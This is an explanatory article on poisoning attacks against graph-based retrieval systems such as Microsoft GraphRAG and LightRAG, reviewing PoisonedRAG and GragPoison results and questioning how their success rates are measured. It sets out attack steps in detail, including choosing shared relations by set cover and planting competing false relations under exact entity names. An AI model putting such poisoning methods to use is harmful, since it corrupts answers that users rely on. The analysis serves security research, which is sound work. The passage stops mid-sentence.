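# Knowledge-graph poisoning through shared relations, and defences against it

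## How a graph-based question-answering system works and where false text gets in

Knowledge-graph poisoning is an attack on software that answers questions from a knowledge graph, a network of named things and the links between them. In these systems, a language model builds the graph from a collection of texts. An attacker gets a false text into the collection, the model adds the falsehood to the graph, and answers that draw on that part of the graph are wrong. Several questions often depend on the same link, so an attacker who falsifies it can corrupt all their answers with one text instead of writing a separate one for each.

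A graph-based question-answering system is a kind of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it fetches material relevant to a question from a store and gives it to a language model to produce the answer. Developers use RAG because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and because its training data ends at some date and may include little or no private or specialised material. The usual RAG design splits the texts into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software embeds it too and gives the model the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

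This works well when a single passage holds the whole answer, but it can fail when the answer depends on two passages. In an invented example, a company's service manual lists seal type A for the Arden pump. A different page covers the seal without mentioning the pump. Technicians remove the seal with a hook tool, replace it every 2,000 operating hours and lubricate it with silicone grease. If someone asks which tool removes the seal on the Arden pump, a similarity search may miss the page with the answer because it shares few words with the question.

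Graph-based RAG stores the passages along with a knowledge graph that a language model has extracted from them. The software can follow the graph's links from the pump to the seal and from the seal to the tool. Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG recur in the research on poisoning. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) presented GraphRAG in *From Local to Global*. LightRAG is a leaner design from a group at the University of Hong Kong.

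### Turning texts into a graph

Microsoft GraphRAG does most of its processing before anyone asks a question. It first cuts each document into chunks. Edge and colleagues explain that longer chunks save money because they need fewer calls to the model, but the model then misses more of the information early in each chunk. *Indexing Dataflow*, Microsoft's documentation for this stage, lists a default chunk size of 300 tokens (word fragments) and mentions good experience with 1,200. The software keeps the chunks and records which ones each extracted item came from (the item's provenance).

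Next, the model goes through the chunks one at a time and lists the entities and relations in each. An entity is a thing named in the text, such as the Arden pump, and it becomes a node of the graph. A relation is a stated link between two entities, such as "the Arden pump uses seal type A", and it becomes an edge. The model also writes a short prose description of each entity and relation. It can go beyond the wording of the text. In an example from Edge and colleagues, a short news item mentions that a firm acquired a chipmaker in 2016 and that the chipmaker has just gone public. The model produces a relation saying that the firm owned the chipmaker from 2016 until the listing, although no sentence in the item puts it that way. The graph therefore holds the model's interpretation of the texts, and a false text can do harm through the graph only if its false content is preserved in that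 interpretation.

The same entity usually appears in many chunks, so the software merges the copies. According to Microsoft, entities merge if they have the same name and type, and relations merge if they have the same source and target. The software collects all the descriptions of a merged item, and the model condenses them into one description meant to keep all the distinct information. In the version that Edge and colleagues tested, names had to match exactly, and the number of copies of a relation became its weight.

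Suppose an attacker adds a page falsely claiming that the Arden pump uses seal type B instead of seal type A. If the page uses the pump's exact name and the model assigns it the same entity type, the claim attaches to the existing pump node. The merging rule does not combine the false relation with the true one because they lead to different targets. The graph now contains two edges from the pump, one to seal type A and one to seal type B, and the rule does not mark them as conflicting. The false edge is a competing relation, meaning that it starts from the same entity as a true relation but leads to a different one. The contradiction can still appear in the pump's description, which the model may have to write from chunks that disagree.

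Once the graph is built, the software uses a clustering method called the Leiden algorithm to find communities, which are groups of entities with many links among themselves. It then repeatedly splits each community into smaller ones until none can be divided further. The pump, its seal and the hook tool would probably be in the same small community, within a larger one about pumps in general.

Finally, the model writes a community summary for every group. The material for a small group may exceed the context window, so Edge and colleagues rank the group's relations by the combined number of links at their two ends and add the descriptions in that order until the space runs out. Well-connected entities therefore go in first. If a larger group's material doesn't fit, the software replaces the detailed descriptions of some subgroups with those subgroups' summaries. A false relation in a subgroup's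 summary can then pass into the larger group's summary, in text written by the model rather than the attacker.

### Three questions that depend on one relation

The manual can be used to answer at least three questions about the seal on the Arden pump: which tool removes it, how often technicians replace it, and which lubricant suits it. All three are multi-hop questions, meaning that the answer requires following two or more relations in turn. Each one requires following the relation from the pump to seal type A, then another from the seal to the answer.

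| Question | First relation | Second relation |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool removes the seal on the Arden pump? | Arden pump uses seal type A | Hook tool removes seal type A |
| How often do technicians replace it? | Arden pump uses seal type A | Seal type A lasts 2,000 operating hours |
| Which lubricant suits it? | Arden pump uses seal type A | Silicone grease suits seal type A |

A question's query subgraph consists of the entities and relations needed to answer it. The term comes from *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents GragPoison, an attack that plants false versions of relations that many questions need. *GraphRAG under Fire* calls two questions related if their query subgraphs have at least one relation in common. A relation that they have in common is a shared relation. In the example, all three questions share the relation "the Arden pump uses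 seal type A", while each relation in the right-hand column is needed for only one question.

When several questions rely on the same relation, falsifying it can make all their answers wrong. Suppose the manual also covers seal type B, which belongs to another pump and is removed with a threaded extractor. A system that accepts the false relation will go from the Arden pump to seal type B, and from there to the threaded extractor. The second step is true, so the attacker only has to falsify the first. The company's own manual supplies the rest of each wrong answer. Answers that don't depend on the false relation, such as who manufactures the pump, should not change.

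### Fetching material for a question

Microsoft GraphRAG answers questions in two main ways. Global search is for questions about the whole collection, such as what its main themes are. The model drafts partial answers from batches of community summaries, scores each from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, and combines the best ones. Local search is for questions about particular things, and the pump questions are of this kind. Liang and colleagues concentrate on local search because following links between entities is the main advantage of a graph over conventional RAG.

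Local search first embeds the question, compares it with the embedded description of every entity and selects the closest entities. Microsoft's *Local Search* describes these entities as access points into the graph, and everything else the software fetches is connected to them. An attacker's false relation can therefore enter the list of relations only if at least one of the two entities it connects is selected.

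For the question about the tool, suppose that the software selects the Arden pump, seal type A and the hook tool. It then gathers every relation that touches at least one of them and ranks the relations by two rules, which Liang and colleagues set out:

- Relations with both ends among the selected entities come before relations with only one end there.
- Within each of these groups, relations whose ends have more links come first. The number of links an entity has is its degree.

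Suppose the pump has degree 6, seal type A has degree 4 and the hook tool has degree 2. The relation between the pump and seal type A scores 6 + 4 = 10, and the relation between seal type A and the hook tool scores 4 + 2 = 6. The pump's relation to a drive motor of degree 9 scores 15, but it ranks below the other two because the software did not select the motor, so only one end of the relation is in the selection. For the same reason, a false relation from the pump to seal type B stays in the lower group as long as seal type B is outside the selection, however well connected seal type B is.

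Bertelsmann's *How Microsoft GraphRAG Works Step by Step*, an engineer's walkthrough of the code, reports that the software sorts the lower group first by how many links the outside entity has to selected entities, and uses combined degree only to break ties. The engineer also found that the ranking ignores a relation's weight by default. If that holds for a given installation, repeating a false relation in twenty documents makes the edge heavier but does not move it up this list. Linking its ends to more entities does move it up.

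The system ranks community summaries separately. According to Liang and colleagues, a community ranks higher the more selected entities it contains, so a group with the pump, the seal and the hook tool ranks above a group with only the pump. According to Bertelsmann, the software instead counts the distinct chunks that mention a community's selected entities and breaks ties by an importance score from the language model. If Bertelsmann's account is right, adding documents about the same few entities would help their community rise, which would not happen under Liang and colleagues' account.

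The software also fetches chunks of the original text. It ranks them first by how close the entities they mention are to the question, then by how many of the relevant relations came from each chunk.

All this has to fit into one context window. The default limit that Bertelsmann reports is 12,000 tokens, with up to 6,000 for original chunks, up to 1,200 for community summaries and the remaining 4,800 for entities and relations. Each community summary is included whole or left out. Relations get only the space left after the entity descriptions, so a low-ranking relation may never reach the model.

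Text from one planted page can reach the answering model as an entity description, as a relation, inside a community summary, and as the original chunk. True statements about the pump can reach it in the same ways. An attacker therefore has to do more than get a false relation into the graph, because the model may see the correct relation next to it.

### How LightRAG differs

*LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025) also cuts texts into chunks, has a language model extract entities and relations, and merges duplicates. It adds an indexing step in which the model gives every entity and relation a summary paragraph and one or more search keys. An entity's only key is its name, but a relation can have several keys, including broad themes that the model derives from the entities the relation connects.

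The larger difference is in how LightRAG handles a question. It uses a language model to extract specific and broad keywords from the question, instead of comparing the whole question with entity descriptions. It then matches the specific keywords to entities and the broad ones to relations. For the question about the tool, "Arden pump" would be a specific keyword and "seal maintenance" a broad one. The software then adds the immediate neighbours of the matched entities and relations. It builds no communities, so an attacker has no community summaries to influence. But it can retrieve a false relation directly through that relation's keys, without first matching either of the connected entities to the question.

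The two designs also take in new text differently. According to Guo and colleagues, LightRAG processes a new document separately and adds its entities and relations to the existing graph. Liang and colleagues report that Microsoft GraphRAG needs complete re-indexing whenever the collection changes. A planted text can therefore take effect in LightRAG soon after it arrives, but not until the next re-indexing in a system that needs a full one.

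LightRAG has changed since it was first described. HKUDS's *LightRAG*, the developers' guide published with the code, lists five query modes. The default since August 2025 combines graph search with ordinary similarity search over text chunks, and an optional second model can re-rank the results. The software can also delete a document and rebuild the entities and relations that depended on it, which would help clean up after an attack once someone has identified the false document.

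By default, HKUDS caps the number of chunks that can contribute to the description of any one entity or relation, and the software stops updating a description once it reaches the cap. This should give some protection from poisoning to the descriptions of entities and relations the collection already covers thoroughly. It would do little against a competing relation, which is a new edge with its own cap, and it would not help if the false text was added early. An attack success rate measured on one version or mode of LightRAG may therefore not apply to another.

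### What the attacker can do, and what counts as success

Studies of these attacks usually assume that the attacker has very little access. In Liang and colleagues' study, the attacker can add a limited amount of false text, called poisoning text, to the collection from which the software builds its graph. The attacker cannot alter the genuine documents, the language model, the retrieval software or the graph itself, but can use a separate language model to help write the false text. In the pump example, a company might index its manuals together with pages from a public maintenance forum, where anybody can post.

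The setting also makes the attack easier by giving the attacker, who prepares the text with the target questions in hand, a fixed list of them within one field, such as medicine or computer security. Someone who wants to mislead pump technicians could guess many of their questions, but is unlikely to guess them all. Success on the listed questions therefore does not establish how well an attack would work on questions the attacker only roughly foresaw.

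Attackers also differ in how much they know about the graph. One who can see it can look up the query subgraph of each target question and find the shared relations there. Liang and colleagues call this attacker KG-aware (KG stands for knowledge graph). Their standard case is the KG-agnostic attacker, who sees neither the graph nor the genuine texts and has to infer the relations from the wording of the questions. From the three pump questions, this attacker can infer that each answer depends on which seal the pump uses, even without knowing that the true answer is seal type A. This inference can be wrong, because the graph may use another name for the pump or link the pump to its seal through a parts kit that no question mentions.

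An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand. For example, if a screwdriver, a threaded extractor and a hammer are all wrong tools for removing a seal, an untargeted attack succeeds when the system tells a technician to use any of them. A targeted attack might succeed only if the system recommends the threaded extractor. One would expect a targeted attack to be harder, since most wrong answers don't count as success.

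The usual measure for both is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions on which the attack achieves its aim. For untargeted attacks, Liang and colleagues define it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{(x,y)\in X} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y} \neq y]$$

Here X is the set of target questions with their correct answers, |X| is the number of questions, x is a question, y is its correct answer and ŷ is the system's answer. The symbol 𝟙 is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For a targeted attack, the condition becomes ŷ = y\*, where y\* is the attacker's chosen answer. If a false seal relation makes two of the three pump answers wrong, the untargeted ASR is 2/3, or about 67%.

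As written, the untargeted formula counts every wrong answer as a successful attack, including answers the system would have got wrong without an attacker. Read literally, it also counts a refusal to answer as a success, although a technician who gets no answer is in much less trouble than one who gets a wrong answer. The formula also doesn't specify how to decide whether two free-text answers agree. "Use the hook tool" and "the hook tool, after draining the housing" should count as the same answer, but a strict text comparison would treat them as different. Two attack success rates are comparable only if the attacks had the same aim and the answers were scored by the same rule.

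## Why poisoning one question at a time loses force in a graph

Researchers attacked conventional RAG before they attacked graphs. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which Liang and colleagues used as their point of comparison, targets each question separately. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer to it, then adds a few short false passages to the collection so that the system gives that answer. The attacker can't read the collection or query the system's language model.

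### How PoisonedRAG works

A false passage must meet two conditions to work. The retriever, the part of the software that fetches passages, must choose it for the target question. The passage must also lead the model to the wrong answer, at least when the model has no other information. These conditions can conflict, since a passage that only repeats the question matches it perfectly but contains no answer.

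Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage from two parts. A language model writes a false text of about 30 words that supports the chosen answer, and the attacker puts the target question in front of it. Including the question helps the passage get retrieved, because few texts have an embedding closer to the question's than the question itself. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can tune the wording further, but this made little difference in the main tests.

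The tests used three public question sets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, with collections of about 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. The attack targeted 100 questions from each set and added five passages per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the targeted questions, respectively. An attack counted as successful if the system's response contained the chosen answer as a string of text. This could include responses that mentioned the false claim only to reject it, so the researchers also checked responses by hand. On Natural Questions with GPT-4, the hand check lowered the success rate from 97% to 92%.

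The attack combines the target question with false text, and each part was also tested alone. On Natural Questions, planting only the question succeeded 3% of the time, although the retriever fetched every planted copy. The false text alone succeeded 69% of the time, and on average about 2.4 of the five retrieved passages were the attacker's. Using both parts raised these figures to 97% and about 4.8 passages. On HotpotQA, the false text alone succeeded 100% of the time, so attaching the question matters mainly where the false text would otherwise be unlikely to rank among the closest matches.

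The software fetched five passages per question and the attacker supplied five, so the model often received only false passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved passages include more false ones than ones with the correct answer. Stressing this weakness helps the paper's case for its own rival attack, but Zou and colleagues' retrieval figures are consistent with the claim. An attacker would find it harder to crowd out correct information in Microsoft GraphRAG, where passages are only one part of the context and much of the rest comes from genuine documents.

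### The same attack on a graph

Liang and colleagues ran the PoisonedRAG attack against conventional RAG and Microsoft GraphRAG on four datasets, each with about 300 multi-hop questions. One dataset comes from MuSiQue, a public benchmark for multi-hop question answering, and the others cover geography, medicine and cyber-security. The language model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The attack added five passages of up to 30 tokens for each question, or about 1,500 passages and up to 45,000 tokens per dataset.

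| Dataset | Success on conventional RAG | Success on Microsoft GraphRAG | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% | 30.8 |
| Geographic | 71.6% | 59.3% | 12.3 |
| Medical | 69.5% | 58.9% | 10.6 |
| Cyber-security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 29.0 |

The attack succeeded less often on the graph in every comparison, but the size of the drop varied widely. Most of that variation comes from the conventional system, where success rates span 28 points, compared with 11 points for Microsoft GraphRAG. Even without a graph, PoisonedRAG's success rate on the geographic and medical questions was well below the 91% to 99% that Zou and colleagues reported, so something else in the set-up must account for that part of the loss. Comparing their 97% with the 57.6% in this table would therefore overstate the graph's effect.

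*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a later survey of attacks on RAG and defences against them, repeats the finding that ordinary poisoning becomes less effective in a graph. *KEPo* (2026), which presents another attack designed for graphs, makes the stronger claim that ordinary poisoning performs poorly there. That claim is hard to reconcile with success rates between 57.6% and 68.4%.

### Where the resistance might come from

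Liang and colleagues propose two causes, one of which is how the software builds the graph. If a false claim appears in only one place and has no support elsewhere, the extracting model may leave it out or correct it, so the false claim remains only in the original chunk.

A model can use its training to correct a claim only if it already knows the subject. It should know plenty of geography, but nothing about which seal the invented Arden pump takes. If general knowledge provided most of the protection, the drop should be especially large on the geographic questions, but it was only 12.3 points. This is weak evidence because the four datasets differ in many other ways, but it gives no reason to expect the model's prior knowledge to help much in a private collection.

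The other proposed cause is that the poisoned relations rank low in retrieval. A passage written for one question tends to add only a relation or two, perhaps leading to an entity that no other text mentions. Such a relation ranks low because it has so few links at its far end. *KEPo* gives a similar explanation, that conventional poisoning produces isolated pieces of graph with low retrieval rankings. It adds that these pieces have high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns their wording a low probability.

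PoisonedRAG's passages are probably not completely isolated in the graph. They begin with the target question, so they name at least some of the entities it is about. If the model extracts those names in their usual form, the false claims attach to nodes that are already in the graph. The attack may lose force because a passage that gives only the wrong final answer, such as the wrong tool for the pump, leaves the true relations in place, and the model can still follow them from the pump to its seal and from the seal to the right tool.

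Attaching the question to a poisoned passage also no longer gets the passage retrieved directly, because local search matches the user's question to entity descriptions rather than to passages. Repeating the question may still help the attack by naming the right entities.

The experiment compares two complete systems and shows that one resists better, but it doesn't isolate either of the proposed causes. Liang and colleagues argue for both causes from examples. They could have tested the first by counting how many of the planted claims were present in the finished graph. They could have tested the second by keeping the same claims in the graph, varying how many links their entities had, and recording which claims reached the answering model. They did test the effect of connectedness in their own attack, GragPoison, by leaving out its supporting relations (extra planted relations that make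 a false one better connected). That gives the second cause some indirect support, but it doesn't show that poor connections limited PoisonedRAG. They ran no comparable test of the first cause.

The attack may also lose force because the context is longer, which has little to do with the graph itself. Five poisoned passages of 30 tokens each can nearly fill a context of five short passages. They would take up just over 1% of the 12,000-token context that Bertelsmann reports as Microsoft GraphRAG's default, even if all five were included. A conventional system that retrieved 12,000 tokens of ordinary passages might resist the attack better too. Comparing the two designs with equally long contexts would help show how much of the protection comes from the graph and how much from the additional text.

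The answering model may also reject false material that reaches it. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis, cites an experiment in which LightRAG retrieved false relations for most of the attacked questions, but the model adopted them in only about half of those cases. If Microsoft GraphRAG behaves similarly, part of its resistance to poisoning comes from the answering model, after the false material has been indexed and retrieved.

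### What the success rates count

Liang and colleagues' untargeted formula includes mistakes the system would have made without an attack. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the system without any attack failed on 30% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 20% from HotpotQA and 17% from MS-MARCO. Zou and colleagues count only the answer the attacker chose, so such a failure would count under their rule only if the system happened to give that answer.

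Liang and colleagues don't state that they excluded questions the system already got wrong. They did measure accuracy without an attack, but on questions that the attacker had not targeted, so there is no baseline for the questions that enter the success rate. The possible effect is easy to work out. Let *e* be the share of target questions the system gets wrong without an attack, and *a* the share of its correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones. If the attack never corrects an error by accident, the reported success rate is

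$$\text{ASR} = e + (1-e)a$$

If Microsoft GraphRAG would have missed 20% of the MuSiQue questions without the attack, the reported 57.6% would mean that the attack spoiled 47% of the answers that would otherwise have been right.

Baseline error affects the comparison between the systems even more. Conventional RAG often struggles with multi-hop questions, so its baseline error could be much higher. As a hypothetical example, if conventional RAG would have missed 40% of the questions in the medical dataset without the attack, and Microsoft GraphRAG 10%, then the attack spoiled 49% of the correct answers on conventional RAG and 54% on Microsoft GraphRAG. Microsoft GraphRAG would then look slightly more vulnerable, although its reported attack success rate is more than 10 points lower.

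There is some reason to worry about such a difference, because Liang and colleagues generated their questions from the graph that Microsoft GraphRAG had built. The facts needed for each answer were therefore already in the graph, in a form the system could follow. Conventional RAG had no similar guarantee that its retriever could find the right passages. Real users also ask about facts that the extracting model missed or misread, and the experiment provides little information about attacks on those questions.

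The medical and cyber-security texts raise a different problem, because the researchers built them from templates. Such text tends to repeat sentence patterns and use the same name for an entity every time. That probably makes extraction cleaner than with clinical notes or security reports, in which one drug or piece of malware may have several names. It isn't obvious whether this favours the attacker or the defender, because consistent names help the software connect true facts but also help a planted claim attach to the right entity. The results on these two datasets are weak evidence of how the attack would fare on messier documents.

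The scoring rule behind the figures is also in some doubt. The same PoisonedRAG success rates appear in Liang and colleagues' comparison of targeted attacks, where only the attacker's chosen answer should count. Both sets of figures can be right only if every wrong answer the system gave was the chosen one, which seems unlikely over hundreds of questions. If only the chosen answer counted, ordinary errors barely affect the figures, and the table compares the systems more fairly. If any wrong answer counted, part of every figure may be mistakes the attacker didn't cause.

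The experiment therefore supports only a modest claim about how well the graph protects against poisoning. PoisonedRAG was less effective in Microsoft GraphRAG, but by Liang and colleagues' count it still succeeded on more than half of the questions in every dataset, even though its passages were designed for another kind of system. In a later test against a graph, passages written for single questions did better than planted relations.

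## Choosing the relations that many questions share

An attacker using GragPoison first looks for relations that several of the target questions need, whereas PoisonedRAG requires separate passages for every question. Liang and colleagues divide the attack into three steps: choosing which relations to falsify, planting the false versions, and adding supporting relations around them. The first step requires only the list of target questions and a language model to analyse them.

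### Working out what each question depends on

The attacker's language model breaks each question into the steps needed to answer it. Each step gives a relation, with a blank for any unknown entity, as in "the Arden pump uses [some seal]". In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the questions are how to mitigate the malware Stuxnet and how to detect it. The model infers that both answers depend on the attack method Stuxnet uses, without access to the method recorded in the graph.

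The model then compares the inferred chains and matches different names for the same entity, such as "the Arden pump" and "the Arden". If it misses a match, it lists two relations where the graph has one, and the attacker writes more text than necessary. Matching names that refer to different entities can weaken the attack more. If the Arden pump comes in two sizes that take different seals and the model treats them as one, the attacker may plant a false relation for only one size, and answers about the other size stay correct.

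The result is a list of relations, each with the questions that depend on it. Because of the blanks, this list is less complete than one made from the graph. Suppose that the Corley pump, another invented model, also uses seal type A. Questions about removing the Arden pump's seal and the Corley pump's seal then share the relation "hook tool removes seal type A". An attacker who can see the graph will find this shared relation. An attacker who has only the questions knows that some tool removes each seal, but cannot tell that the tool and the seal type are the same for both pumps. This attacker can group questions that name the same entity, but will often miss a relation shared further along the chain.

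### Covering the questions with as few relations as possible

The attacker wants to falsify as few relations as possible while affecting every target question. Liang and colleagues treat this as the set-cover problem, a standard problem in computer science. Let X be the set of target questions and Rₓ the relations inferred for question x. A relation r covers every question that depends on it:

$$X_r = \{x \in X : r \in R_x\}$$

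The attacker looks for the smallest set of relations R that together cover all the questions:

$$\bigcup_{r \in R} X_r = X$$

Each question needs only one relation in R, because one false step usually makes the rest of the chain wrong.

Computer scientists know of no method that always finds the smallest set quickly when the list is long. Liang and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step without looking ahead:

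1. For each relation, count the uncovered questions that depend on it.
2. Choose the relation with the highest count.
3. Remove the questions it covers from the list.
4. Repeat until no questions are left.

The greedy algorithm may choose more relations than necessary, but there is a known limit on how many more. If no relation covers more than d questions, the algorithm chooses at most H(d) times the smallest possible number, where

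$$H(d) = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{d}$$

H(d) is about 2.1 when d is 4 and about 2.9 when d is 10. It grows roughly as fast as the natural logarithm of d. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm has a substantially better guarantee for every list.

### An example with six questions

Suppose an attacker who can see the graph wants to corrupt the answers to these questions:

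1. Which tool removes the seal on the Arden pump?
2. Which company supplies the tool that removes the seal on the Arden pump?
3. How often do technicians replace the seal on the Arden pump?
4. Which lubricant suits the seal on the Arden pump?
5. Which tool removes the seal on the Corley pump?
6. Which company supplies the tool that removes the seal on the Corley pump?

Four relations are shared by at least two questions. The last column of the table shows what happens if question 4 asks about the Corley pump's lubricant instead.

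| Relation | Questions it covers | Questions it covers after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Arden pump uses seal type A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Corley pump uses seal type A | 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Hook tool removes seal type A | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| Dunmore supplies the hook tool | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |

The attacker can ignore the relations for the replacement interval and the lubricant, because each covers only one question, and a pump relation covers that question as well as other questions.

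With the original list, the Arden pump relation and the hook tool relation each cover four questions, more than any other relation. If the algorithm picks the Arden pump relation, questions 5 and 6 remain, and the Corley pump relation covers both. If it picks the hook tool relation, questions 3 and 4 remain, and the Arden pump relation covers both. Either way it needs two relations, which is the minimum because no single relation covers all six questions.

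After the change, the hook tool relation is the only one that covers four questions, so the algorithm picks it first. Questions 3 and 4 remain, but they now concern different pumps and no relation covers both, so the algorithm has to add both pump relations, for a total of three. The two pump relations would have covered all six questions by themselves, so the attacker falsifies the hook tool relation unnecessarily. The total is still within the guarantee, which allows up to four relations here.

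An attacker without the graph would happen to do better on the changed list. The attacker wouldn't know that the same tool removes both seals, so the algorithm would choose the two pump relations right away.

The system may still answer a covered question correctly if it can find the answer without following the chain, for example if another page of the manual states directly that the hook tool removes the Arden pump's seal. The formulation also treats all relations as equally easy to falsify, although one that appears on forty pages may be harder to displace than one that appears once. The smallest set of relations may therefore not produce the most wrong answers.

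### Measuring the saving

Liang and colleagues measure the attack's efficiency in two ways. Queries per poisoning (QPP) is the average number of target questions that each poisoned relation affects. Tokens per query (TPQ) is the total length of the poisoning text divided by the number of target questions. If QPP counts each question once, the two measures are

$$\text{QPP} = \frac{|X|}{|R|} \qquad\qquad \text{TPQ} = \frac{\text{tokens of poisoning text}}{|X|}$$

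For example, an attacker who uses 360 tokens to falsify one relation shared by three questions has a QPP of 3 and a TPQ of 120.

QPP includes questions the attack fails to corrupt. Liang and colleagues give PoisonedRAG a QPP of exactly 1, although it fails on many of its targets. A high QPP therefore shows that the attacker has grouped many questions, but the grouping could be wrong.

When the attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4o and could not see the graph, each poisoned relation covered an average of 3.4 questions in the geographic dataset, 3.2 in the medical one and 2.3 in the cyber-security one. A list of 300 questions would therefore need about 90 to 130 poisoned relations. Multiplying each average by the attack success rate gives 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2 wrong answers per poisoned relation, respectively. The cyber-security questions share fewer relations, but the attack succeeds on more of them, which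 makes up most of the difference.

### Seeing the graph instead of guessing

Liang and colleagues also gave the attacker the query subgraph of each target question, so the first step no longer requires guessing. They ran both versions with GPT-4o and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, a much smaller model from Meta. Each pair in the table gives the result for the attacker who guesses, then for the one who sees the subgraph. Any wrong answer counts as a successful attack.

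| Dataset | Attacker's model | Questions per relation | Success rate | Tokens per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic | GPT-4o | 3.4 → 4.2 | 76.1% → 81.1% | 104.7 → 88.4 |
| Geographic | Llama | 3.1 → 4.2 | 58.7% → 81.7% | 74.8 → 53.3 |
| Medical | GPT-4o | 3.2 → 3.9 | 75.8% → 83.5% | 133.0 → 112.6 |
| Medical | Llama | 3.0 → 3.9 | 72.9% → 72.7% | 95.6 → 77.8 |
| Cyber-security | GPT-4o | 2.3 → 3.3 | 96.4% → 98.2% | 116.5 → 81.1 |
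| Cyber-security | Llama | 2.1 → 3.3 | 96.9% → 92.0% | 103.8 → 68.0 |

In every case, the attacker covered more questions with each relation when it could see the graph. With GPT-4o, seeing the graph also cut the text needed per question by 15% to 30%. Nearly all of that reduction comes from better grouping, because the attacker writes about the same amount for each relation but falsifies fewer relations. For the cyber-security questions, multiplying tokens per query by questions per relation gives about 268 tokens per relation, whether the attacker sees the graph or guesses.

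The effect on success is less consistent. GPT-4o gained between 2 and 8 percentage points from seeing the graph. Llama gained 23 points on the geographic questions and nothing on the medical ones, and lost 5 points on the cyber-security ones.

Liang and colleagues attribute Llama's weaker results mainly to mistakes in identifying the entities and relations behind the questions. The geographic results fit this explanation well, because Llama did about as well as GPT-4o once it no longer had to guess. When it did have to guess, its success rate was 17 points lower than GPT-4o's, but its QPP was only slightly lower, at 3.1 against 3.4. Llama apparently grouped almost as many questions together, but more often around the wrong relation.

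On the other two datasets, seeing the graph didn't raise Llama's success rate, so bad guesses about relations don't seem to have caused many of its failures there. Perhaps the template-built medical and security texts led to questions whose relations even a small model could infer. Llama was still 11 points behind GPT-4o on the medical questions when both could see the graph, so its weakness there must lie in a later step, such as writing the false text.

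Hiding the graph therefore offers little protection against an attacker with a capable model. Some attackers may also be able to reconstruct part of it. If most of the collection is public, they can run the same software on the same documents and get a similar, though probably not identical, graph.

### Longer chains

The selection step works the same way for longer chains. The question about who supplies the tool for the Arden pump's seal takes three hops, from the pump to the seal, from the seal to the tool, and from the tool to the supplier. Its set Rₓ has three relations instead of two, and the attacker still needs to falsify only one. The extra relation is one more that other questions on the list might share.

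Longer chains also give the false path more chances to rejoin the true one. Suppose the system accepts the false claim that the Arden pump uses seal type B, and concludes that a threaded extractor removes the seal. If Dunmore supplies both the threaded extractor and the hook tool, the system will still name the right supplier. This can also happen in a two-hop question, for example if both seal types last 2,000 hours.

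### When the questions have little in common

The saving depends on the questions sharing relations. Six questions about six different pumps, with no parts or tools in common, would require six false relations, so the QPP would be 1, the same as for PoisonedRAG.

GragPoison would then need more text than PoisonedRAG, because it uses more text per relation than PoisonedRAG uses per question. The GPT-4o results work out to roughly 270 to 430 tokens per relation for GragPoison, compared with about 150 per question for PoisonedRAG. Each relation therefore has to cover between about 1.8 and 2.8 questions before GragPoison saves any text. All three datasets were above their break-even points, but the cyber-security questions were not far above, at 2.3 per relation against a break-even of 1.8. Even below break-even, an attacker might prefer GragPoison for its higher success rate.

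The overlap among real questions is hard to estimate. Liang and colleagues generated their questions from the graph, so the overlap they measured depends partly on how they drew them. Technicians might ask mostly about a few common pumps, which would help the attacker, or their questions might be spread over thousands of parts. The measured range of 2.3 to 3.4 questions per relation does not show which is more typical.

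Relying on a shared relation also means that one wrong guess can make the attack fail on several questions. If the attacker assumes that three questions depend on which seal the Arden pump uses, but the system answers them from a maintenance schedule that doesn't include the seal type, the false relation affects none of them. An attacker who poisons the three questions separately doesn't lose all of them to one bad assumption. Suppose every attempt has a 75% chance of success, whether it targets one question or a relation shared by three. Both attackers average 2.25 wrong answers, but the one who relies on the shared relation has a 25% chance of getting none, compared with less than 2% for three independent attempts.

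## Planting a false relation that the system accepts

In the second step of GragPoison, the attacker writes text that plants a false version of each relation chosen in the first step. The text changes an answer only if the extracting model turns the false claim into a relation, the software stores that relation next to the true one, local search fetches it for the target questions, and the answering model accepts it even though its input will often include the true relation as well.

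### Changing one end of a relation

Liang and colleagues write a relation as a pair of entities, r = (u, v). A competing relation keeps the first entity and replaces the second:

$$r^* = (u, v^*), \qquad v^* \neq v$$

In the pump example, u is the Arden pump, v is seal type A and v\* is seal type B. The attacker keeps u because the questions name it, which makes local search likely to select it and consider every relation attached to it, including the false one.

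The notation leaves out the kind of link, but the false text has to claim the same kind of link as the true relation. A page claiming that a distributor sells the Arden pump in a bundle with seal type B would connect the right two entities without stating which seal the pump uses. The false text also has to use the pump's usual name, so that the claim attaches to the existing node.

Storage is probably the easiest stage for the attacker, because the merging rule leaves both edges in place.

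### Matching several questions with one text

PoisonedRAG gets a passage retrieved by putting the target question in front of it. This is awkward when one false relation is meant to affect the answers to four questions, because the attacker would have to quote all four. *KEPo* adds that text modelled on a question usually lacks a complete statement linking two entities, so the extracting model finds little in it to add to the graph.

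Liang and colleagues instead aim for a false relation that is close to all the questions that depend on the true one:

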